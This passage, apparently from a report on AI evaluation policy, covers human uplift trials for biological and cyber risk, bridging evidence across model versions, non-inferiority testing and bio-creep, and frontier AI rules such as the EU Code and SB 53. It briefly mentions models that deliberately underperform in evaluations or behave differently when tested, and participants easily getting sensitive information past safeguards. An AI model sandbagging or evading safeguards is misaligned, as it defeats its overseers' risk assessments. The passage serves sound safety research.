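Later researchers can reuse a trial only if they know which system each participant had. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts any edited prompt, upgraded tool or changed threshold as a new version, along with any silent update a provider makes under an unchanged name. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which evaluates software that matches patients to trials, counts only substantive changes as new versions and calls for local retesting after each. The looser definition is more practical for deciding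 when to retest, but the strict one is better for keeping records because nobody knows in advance which small change will matter.

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include advice to pin the model version, meaning to keep using one fixed version, and to check how far the results depend on any changes to the system. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes research better, and researchers who rely on a consumer app often can't pin anything. But many of the details the guidelines ask for are cheap to record. Together with what the designs above require, they suggest the following list:

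| Record | Why later researchers need it |
|---|---|
| Model name, exact version, settings, prompts and any fine-tuning | To know what the trial tested |
| Interface, tools and data sources | These can change the replies even if the model stays the same |
| Date and version of every session | To compare results before and after an update |
| A rule for updates, written in advance, and a log of changes with reasons | To tell planned changes from attempts to rescue a failing trial |
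| Inputs and outputs, as far as privacy allows | To run a new version on the same inputs and count disagreements |
| Users' training, instructions and actual use | To judge whether new users would respond in the same way |
| Other AI that each group used | To know what the product added |

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis is evidence only for the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that researchers tested. If specialists caught the model's mistakes during the trial, a clinic without specialists can't expect the same benefit.

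Researchers must also be able to link these records to one another. Google identified both Gemini models, dated the change and saved the conversations. But students in Sierra Leone shared tablets in pairs, and different pairs used the same tablet in different lessons, so Google could not match a conversation to any one student's test score.

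## Randomized trials of dangerous assistance

The nearest equivalent to a clinical trial in frontier AI safety is the human uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers usually let some participants use AI and others only the internet, give everyone the same task, and compare how many succeed. A large difference between the groups is usually good news in trials of tutors or medical tools, but it is bad news in studies of biological or cyber risk, where the outcome is a capability that could hurt people.

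Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so participants work on a safe task that requires similar skills. This makes the evidence indirect even before anyone updates the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing how well uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar tasks before using that task as a stand-in for the dangerous one, though its worked example uses assumed numbers.

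Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend reporting an uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 10% of people succeed with AI and 5% without, the ratio is 2. If some people succeed with AI but nobody does without it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has given people a new ability.

### The Active Site trial

Earlier hands-on studies were mostly small or short, such as the pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run by the nonprofit Active Site. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June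 26 and August 22, 2025.

Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which were considered core because someone building a virus from scratch would need all three skills. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

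Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

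None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture comes close, and it is significant among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). But people who keep attending with AI may differ from those who keep attending without it, so randomization only partly protects that comparison from bias. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

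### How much nine completions can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks. If two more in the AI group had done so, its rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help. The measured uplift ratio is 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so if the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more completions. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. A conventional two-sided test would need about 640 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the observed rate.

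Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that novices are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI as without it. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value according to the model, is 0.74 to 2.62. The model also gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Combining the tasks adds many more successes to the analysis, but they decided to do it after the trial, and it assumes that results on the easier tasks are informative about the harder ones.

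The trial therefore doesn't show that AI gave no uplift. For such results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers choose the smallest uplift that would matter and check whether they can rule out an uplift that large or larger. The Active Site result is reassuring if that threshold is a ratio of 5, an example they give, but inconclusive if it is 2. A GRADE reviewer judging imprecision would also have to choose this threshold.

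### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift when novices worked only at a computer. Participants attempted problems from eight biology benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

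The critical commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from 5% to only 17%. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

This study is also weaker than the Active Site trial. On six of its eight benchmarks, it tested only ten of its 57 participants, and those ten alternated between using AI and not using it instead of being randomly assigned. But participants in both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in model generation can't explain why the results differ so much.

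The comparison suggests that an AI model's benchmark score is a poor surrogate for what a novice can do with the model in a laboratory. Novices often fail to use all of a model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, and in the Active Site trial 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. Novices get even less from a model when the work is physical. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Professional scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the lab.

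Other evidence suggests that AI can help novices in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

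Benchmarks were more useful when models did badly on them. In a post for METR, a researcher on the Active Site trial explains that companies could once use scores below expert level to help rule out risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, but a high score doesn't show that novices have become dangerous. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, although the hardest still distinguish between models.

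### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, how many participants they expected to complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median prediction | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
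| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual rates, but their two medians imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, the same as the combined model's estimate for the three core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2. Virologists may have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

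The result changed opinions about risk only a little. The forecasters' median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a different result. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They therefore associate a fivefold uplift, which is the threshold, with about twice the risk. A government that would not accept a doubling should choose a lower threshold, and would then need a larger trial.

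### When the model changes during the study

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The paper identifies nine threats to validity, most of which researchers in other fields would recognize. Participants in the comparison group may secretly use AI. People who know they have AI may perform differently because they expect it to help. Students may be poor substitutes for real attackers, and a study that finds no uplift on one route to harm can't rule out uplift on others.

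Paskov and colleagues consider a change to the model during the study to be the threat specific to language models. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests although its name had not changed. The team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches every AI user at once, the trial measures the effect of a changing product, as in Sierra Leone. If it reaches only some of them, participants in the same group receive different treatments.

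Interviewees suggested versioned snapshots as a remedy. The developer would keep an identifiable copy of the model and its settings available until the study ends, through a secure system if necessary. Researchers can't arrange this without the developer's help, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

Active Site deliberately let the models in its trial change. Participants in the AI group received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Like Google's update in Sierra Leone, the changes were realistic but obscured how much any one model helped. Using a fixed snapshot would have made the result easier to interpret, but the result would still have become outdated.

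According to the post for METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, which took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The post proposes running RCTs about twice a year and using them to check the benchmark tests that companies can run for each release. Researchers can easily give participants another model once they have recruited them, as the post notes, but measuring each model's effect separately would require enough participants for each one, and the Active Site trial was already too small to measure the effect of all its models together.

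### Why null results expire first

Suppose that each new model helps novices at least as much as the one before. A finding that a model gives dangerous help then also applies to stronger models, while a null result applies only to the tested model and weaker ones, because a newer model might still help. Developers are trying to make models stronger, so null results are the ones that may expire. With the antibody drugs for covid-19, the positive findings expired because the virus changed in a way that weakened the drugs.

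The best evidence that the Active Site result has aged comes from the trial's records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They examined one task that required participants to make some choices at a computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached that point as having requested the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use the right materials and method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task.

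Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had given wrong advice, which helps explain the low success rate that many people had taken as proof that laboratory work depends on skills text can't teach. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Novices with newer models might still fail, since the novices in the trial who chose wrongly might also have failed at the practical work. But at least one cause of the null result has weakened, so it would be unwise to apply the result to a 2026 model.

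Anthropic's own tests show a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' review reports that the uplift ratio on a virus-reconstruction task rose from 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. The review gives no sample sizes for these figures, so some of the rise could be noise.

Positive results can also fail to carry over, sometimes because they were wrong to begin with. The argument that they persist applies only to real effects. For a different task, drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, the same review lists a significant uplift ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later Anthropic report gives that model a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant.

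A positive result can also become outdated when a developer adds safeguards. If a company finds that its model gives dangerous help and then adds a filter that works, the product becomes safer even though the model is just as capable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, though, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. And if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters. A positive result is therefore likely to stay valid longer for an open-weight model than for a hosted product whose safeguards are still improving.

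Changes in users mostly strengthen the asymmetry. As people get better at using AI, a model that gave no uplift in 2025 might give some later, even without an update. But the comparison group's tools also improve, which can shrink the measured effect even as both groups become more capable, as in the tutor example. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees compared this to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. Trials meant to track danger over time should therefore report how many people succeed in each group, as well as the ratio between the groups.

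A more recent trial, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, extends the method to cyberattacks with 157 participants, but it ended in January 2026, before most of the year's models came out. Active Site plans to repeat its own study. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

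Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist needs less help to do serious damage, so AI could make experts more dangerous well before it makes novices dangerous. This is a strong objection to relying on null results, because a null result in novices may not apply to experts using the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and experts would have less trouble with either. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also notes that uplift may depend on users' expertise. The objection is weaker against positive results, because if novices can do what once required years of training, many more people could attempt it.

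The post for METR notes that the trial tested only one kind of threat and calls for pilot studies of expert uplift. These will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and may show no uplift on a standard task they can already do. Researchers would have to give them new problems, but success on those is harder to define and the results may themselves be dangerous.

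## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Medical regulators routinely let results from an old version of a product support a new one. Manufacturers change the strains in influenza vaccines most years without running a new efficacy trial, and medical device makers can often update their software without one. Instead, they supply bridging evidence, a smaller study or an argument that connects the new version to the old results.

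Applying evidence from one version of a model to the next raises the problem GRADE calls indirectness, because the new version may differ in a way that changes its effect. The old evidence can be safely carried over only if someone already knows which differences matter and can measure them sooner than the outcome itself. Researchers know much more about these differences for vaccines than for most software.

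### Influenza vaccine strains

Influenza viruses evolve quickly, so an FDA advisory panel normally meets each year to recommend strains for the next winter's vaccines. For the March 12, 2026 meeting, the FDA asked the panel to review surveillance of circulating viruses, laboratory comparisons of those viruses, and human blood tests. Manufacturers can then file a "strain change supplement" to an existing license. On July 1, the FDA approved the vaccine Flucelvax for the 2026–2027 season, according to Pharma Now's *Seqirus Gains FDA Approval for Flucelvax for 2026–2027 Influenza Season* (2026).

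This bridge is fairly safe because the manufacturing process stays the same from year to year and researchers have a marker of protection. The marker comes from a hemagglutination inhibition (HI) test, which measures how well antibodies in a blood sample stop the virus from clumping red blood cells. People with more of these antibodies are generally less likely to catch influenza. An older FDA document, *Guidance for Industry*, explains how manufacturers can use the marker to extend a trial's results to people the trial left out. If those people's antibody response is comparable to the participants', the vaccine probably protects them too.

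The HI response is an imperfect marker. The same guidance says future trials might establish a true correlate of protection, meaning an immune response that reliably predicts protection. When the FDA grants accelerated approval to a new influenza vaccine, it accepts the HI response as a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit. ContagionLive (2026) reported preliminary estimates that the season's vaccines were 30% to 41% effective in people aged 65 and over, lower than in previous seasons, and nobody yet knew why. The bridge therefore supports the claim that the new vaccine will help, but not a precise estimate of how much. Researchers estimate effectiveness every winter, so regulators can at least find out when a bridge was weaker than they expected.

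The FDA also uses this route for pandemic vaccines, noting that nobody can run an efficacy trial against a virus that isn't circulating yet. Manufacturers can instead test a prototype in advance to establish the dose, immune response and safety, then add the actual strain when it appears. Frontier AI developers have a similar problem, because they can't wait for a catastrophe to test how well their safeguards prevent one.

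Reports suggested that the US health department might require placebo trials for all vaccines, including yearly strain updates. The Alliance for Aging Research objected in *VRBPAC Written Comments* (2026) that such trials would delay vaccines and expose participants to preventable harm without producing meaningful new data. The claim about data is overstated, because effectiveness varies between seasons and a trial would measure it. But a trial must run through an influenza season to count infections, so it would usually report after that season ended. AI trials have the same timing problem, and AI developers have no equivalent of the HI test to use instead.

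### Devices that resemble earlier devices

The FDA's 510(k) route, which most of the AI devices described earlier took, requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

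Relying on a predicate's evidence is safe if the predicate works and engineers understand how the new device differs from it. A new pump with a familiar motor and a different case may need only bench tests. But a predicate can have a predicate of its own, and the chain can go back to a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when the modern device law took effect. A gap in clinical testing can therefore pass from one device to the next for decades.

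### Changes approved in advance

Device makers generally need to file a new FDA submission before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets them avoid this for a class of future changes, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the original device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes.

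The FDA finalized its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the agency broadened the title from machine learning to AI in general but otherwise stayed close to its draft.

ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist, might suit such a plan. It is an example in Feng, Emerson and Simon's *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). ContaCT detected 87% of blockages and correctly identified 89% of scans without one. If its maker wanted to retrain it on more scans, the plan could require each new version to match those figures, within a stated margin, on fresh scans that neuroradiologists have read. Adding patients' health records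 as an input would be riskier, because hospitals change how they record such data.

The plan is safe if experts can recognize a right answer and the change affects patients mainly through accuracy. Chen and Oberst's bounds for models outside a trial require a similar assumption. This assumption is plausible for an alert about a blocked artery, but much less so for a chatbot whose developer swaps in the next frontier model, because the change may alter its tone, reply length, refusals and mistakes. A manufacturer could hardly write a test protocol for all of these changes before the model exists.

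### Testing that a new version is no worse

All three routes depend on a judgment that the new version is close enough to the old one. A study that finds no significant difference can't establish this, because it may have been too small to detect one.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers begin by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule that out. Let p be the share of cases that a version gets right, and let δ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that the researchers will accept as no worse. The hypotheses are:

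H₀: p(new) ≤ p(old) − δ

H₁: p(new) > p(old) − δ

Researchers reject H₀, and call the new version non-inferior, if the whole 95% confidence interval for p(new) − p(old) lies above −δ.

Suppose the hospitals with the symptom chatbot choose a margin of 2 percentage points and test each version on 5,000 cases. The old version gives the right advice in 90% of cases and the new one in 89.5%. The interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 0.7 points, so the new version passes. With only 1,000 cases each, the new version would fail even if both scored exactly 90%, because the interval would run from about −2.6 to 2.6 points, which extends below the −2 point limit.

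A worse version of a model can pass a non-inferiority test that is too insensitive to detect the difference. If the test cases are so easy that any version gets 99% of them right, a version that is much worse on hard cases will pass. Non-inferiority tests therefore need cases on which a worse version would do worse.

The margin must also be smaller than the benefit the original trial established. In the larger tutor trial, the effect on pass rates was 6 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 9.1. A margin of 3 points would let a new version lose all the benefit the trial reliably showed. A margin of 2 points would leave a little of it, but two updates that each lost nearly 2 points could eliminate it.

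### Eight updates and 16 points

The hospitals must also decide which old version to compare with. If they always use the version just before the update, the permitted losses add up. After k updates, the true accuracy could fall by up to k × δ. With a margin δ of 2 points, eight updates could lower the chatbot's accuracy from 90% to 74%.

| Updates so far | Lowest accuracy allowed, compared with the latest version | Lowest accuracy allowed, compared with the original |
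|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 86% | 88% |
| 4 | 82% | 88% |
| 8 | 74% | 88% |

A loss of 16 points is the worst case. A version that is 2 points worse has only about a 2.5% chance of passing each test. But a version that is 1 point worse has about a 37% chance of passing when the test uses 5,000 cases per version. A developer that tries three such versions, each on fresh cases, has about a 75% chance that at least one passes. Eight such updates would add up to a loss of 8 points, even though each had passed a proper test. At the pace of Google's releases in autumn 2026, eight updates would take about 14 weeks.

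The hospitals could instead shrink the margin to a quarter of a point, so that eight updates could lose at most 2 points in total. Each test would then need 64 times as many cases. Comparing every version with the original gives the same protection without requiring more cases, as long as the original is still available to test.

But the original version is a poor comparator once the product has improved. If version 4 reached 96%, version 5 could drop to 88% and still pass. The safest choice is to compare each new version with every version the hospitals have approved, so that it has to pass against the best of them.

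### Bio-creep in simulated devices

Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep. Feng and colleagues studied how it could affect machine-learning devices when a manufacturer keeps proposing updates and a fixed policy approves or rejects them. They argue that the danger is greater for software than for drugs because updates are fast and easy. They also note that manufacturers sometimes change a product for commercial reasons, such as to make it hard for competitors to compare their own products against it.

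The simulated devices sort patients into those with and without a condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device correctly identifies as not having it. An update is acceptable if it is better on one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

The simple policies approved every update, approved none, compared each update with the latest approved version, or compared it with the original. Feng and colleagues also designed two stricter policies. The first, BAC, requires an update to be acceptable relative to every approved version, starting with the oldest. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a period. Each test uses part of an error budget and returns it later, so a manufacturer can't win approval just by trying often enough. The second,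 BABR, gives back some of the budget when an update is clearly superior.

They ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the approved versions. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals get gradually worse (final version) | Proposals rise and fall in quality (final version) | Proposals learn from growing data (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
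| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Any single proposal could look like a reasonable trade-off. The policy that compared each proposal with the latest version approved about nine updates on average, and the device lost roughly 7 points on both measures. In the second simulation, the same policy did best, and comparing with the original did badly because the original was weak and later versions easily beat it. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

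Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without losing many good updates. That is fair when the policies are compared with other kinds of test. But when the proposed updates were trained on growing data, approving all of them gave an average sensitivity almost 10 points higher than BAC did, because a cautious policy leaves patients with an older device while evidence accumulates. Such caution is justified only if bad updates are reasonably likely or do serious damage.

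The guarantees also assume that the patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Average sensitivity over the whole simulation was closer, at 68.7% for BAC and 71.2% for never updating. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for policies that still work when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. Their study covers only predictive accuracy, so it would not detect an update that made doctors trust the device too much.

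### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The frontier AI rule that most resembles substantial equivalence is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The rule lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, judging each systemic risk separately, such as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe the Code as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act.

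To qualify as the reference, a model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and was reported to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, but a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

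The exception for models from before July 2025 resembles the 1976 rule for medical devices. Time on the market is some evidence of safety, but the absence of a rare catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that one won't happen.

The new model must then meet three conditions. One is that the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" way in which the risk could come about. A model that could operate a laboratory robot when the reference model could not would probably fail this condition, even if it knew no more biology.

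The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. This is a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed, because a higher score on a test of dangerous capability is worse. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which matters because two models with nearly perfect scores on an easy test may differ greatly in what they can do.

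The last condition is that the developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater. This covers some of what benchmarks miss, but it depends on what the developer knows and how hard the developer has looked. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, but give no number.

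A model that meets the conditions escapes several duties:

| Duty under the Code | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the risk report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
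| Publish a summary of the risk report, where needed to manage risks | If the model qualifies |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework, where needed to manage risks | If all the developer's models qualify |

The main thing the developer can skip is outside scrutiny. It must still do its own assessment of the model, report to the AI Office and explain in the report how the model meets each condition.

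If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows that it is dangerous, the developer of a model that relies on it has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped duties. Six months is longer than the average model generation in CGD's figures, so the developer could replace the dependent model before the deadline.

The Code may also let small increases in capability add up across exempted models, because it doesn't explicitly require that outsiders have tested the reference model. A developer could arguably assess model A in full, exempt model B by comparison with A, and then exempt model C by comparison with B, with a minor increase in capability at each step. Gemini 4 Neon scored one point above its predecessor on a general index. A gap that small on a test of dangerous capability might well count as minor, but eight such gaps added together might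 not. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting as references only models that outsiders have tested.

### What triggers a new assessment

Developers that don't claim equivalence need another rule for deciding when a change is large enough to matter. Under the Code, a developer must update its risk report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, and serious incidents as examples. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the case would no longer hold. These are close to the expiry condition a graded standard needs.

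California's SB 53 has a simpler trigger. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by treating an update as a separate, small training run.

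California's law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. New York's amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a report under the same condition, in almost the same words (New York State Senate, 2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) traces this report requirement to California's law.

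| | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to doubt the case for accepting the risks | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
| Who decides first | The developer | The developer, under its own published criteria |
| What the developer must do | Reassess the risks and update its report to the AI Office | Publish a report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
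| Fixed interval | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | None for the report; yearly review of the framework |

Letting developers write the definition avoids a fixed threshold for training or computing, which would soon be outdated. Outsiders can also read and criticize the criteria. But a developer could set a high bar for "substantially modified" and release many small updates without a new report. Neither state requires the developer to add those updates together. Requiring developers to compare each model with the last version that had a report would prevent most of this and add little work.

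Anthropic's safety framework has relied on thresholds more than on comparisons with earlier models. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. A fixed threshold prevents creep, because small increases eventually reach it. But someone has to judge what "sufficiently far" means, and the distance usually shrinks with each release.

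Threshold definitions can change too. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified its definition of the threshold for automating AI research, a change it said did not significantly alter the policy's substance. By July it was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A finding that one model was below a threshold is comparable with a newer model's result only if both assessments used the same definition.

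Anthropic's current policy centers on Risk Reports, which explain why the company is continuing to develop and deploy its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report if the decision to continue relies partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other companies' models. The policy requires an independent reviewer only when the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls "highly capable" a very high bar.

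Marginal risk also depends on what a model is compared with. If each company accepts a model only slightly more dangerous than its competitors' latest, every release may look acceptable while the total risk across the industry keeps rising. GovAI notes that the reports at least let Anthropic say when it considers the industry's overall risk too high.

### Whether frontier AI has a marker of protection

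For frontier AI, an equivalent of the HI test would be a quick measurement that predicts whether a new model will contribute to severe harm. Benchmarks are quick, but the studies of novices suggest that they poorly predict what people can do with a model in a laboratory. Developers can also measure how often testers get past a model's safeguards, but attackers may later use methods that the testers didn't try.

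Researchers could link antibodies to protection because many people catch influenza every winter, but AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check whether a marker predicts them. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, which is not a concern with a blood sample. Samwald and colleagues require developers to minimize the risk that a model deliberately underperforms during evaluation.

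Frontier AI has nothing comparable to the vaccine's marker. The closest substitute is a model's failure at a step that a particular route to harm requires. If the model can't do that step even when skilled testers try to get the best out of it, it is unlikely to enable harm by that route. Low scores on biology tests can still show this for small models, but frontier models no longer score low on most of them, so evaluators are losing this substitute.

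A more capable successor is therefore almost never equivalent for safety purposes, even if it is clearly non-inferior as a tutor or a medical adviser. The improvement lets the evidence of benefit carry over but undermines the evidence of safety. Better safeguards don't change this under the Code, because a model with materially higher scores on dangerous capabilities fails the benchmark condition regardless of its filters. A full assessment is still the right default, even though a developer might reasonably object that the whole product has become safer, because filters can fail and anyone who stole the model would not have to use them.

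Evidence that a model is dangerous usually carries over to the next version, as do test methods and some parts of the safety argument that don't depend on the model. A long record without accidents carries over much less well, because it comes from the earlier version.

The practical objection is that evaluations take too long. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, while Google released four models in seven weeks. Assessments can overlap, but developers will still be tempted to call each new model similar to the last. They could reduce this temptation by fully assessing their strongest model first and using it as the reference for weaker ones. The Code's benchmark condition is easy to meet only when the model being compared is less capable than the reference. Each weaker model would still need its own check for bad behavior, since a less capable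 model doesn't necessarily behave better.

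## Showing that rare, severe harm is unlikely

Researchers show a benefit by observing it, as when more students pass with an AI tutor than without it. To show that a severe harm is rare, they have to test for it and not find it. But they would also not find it if they ran too few tests, tested the wrong situations or didn't notice the harm when it happened.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a model causes the harm in one use. If n tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

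(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

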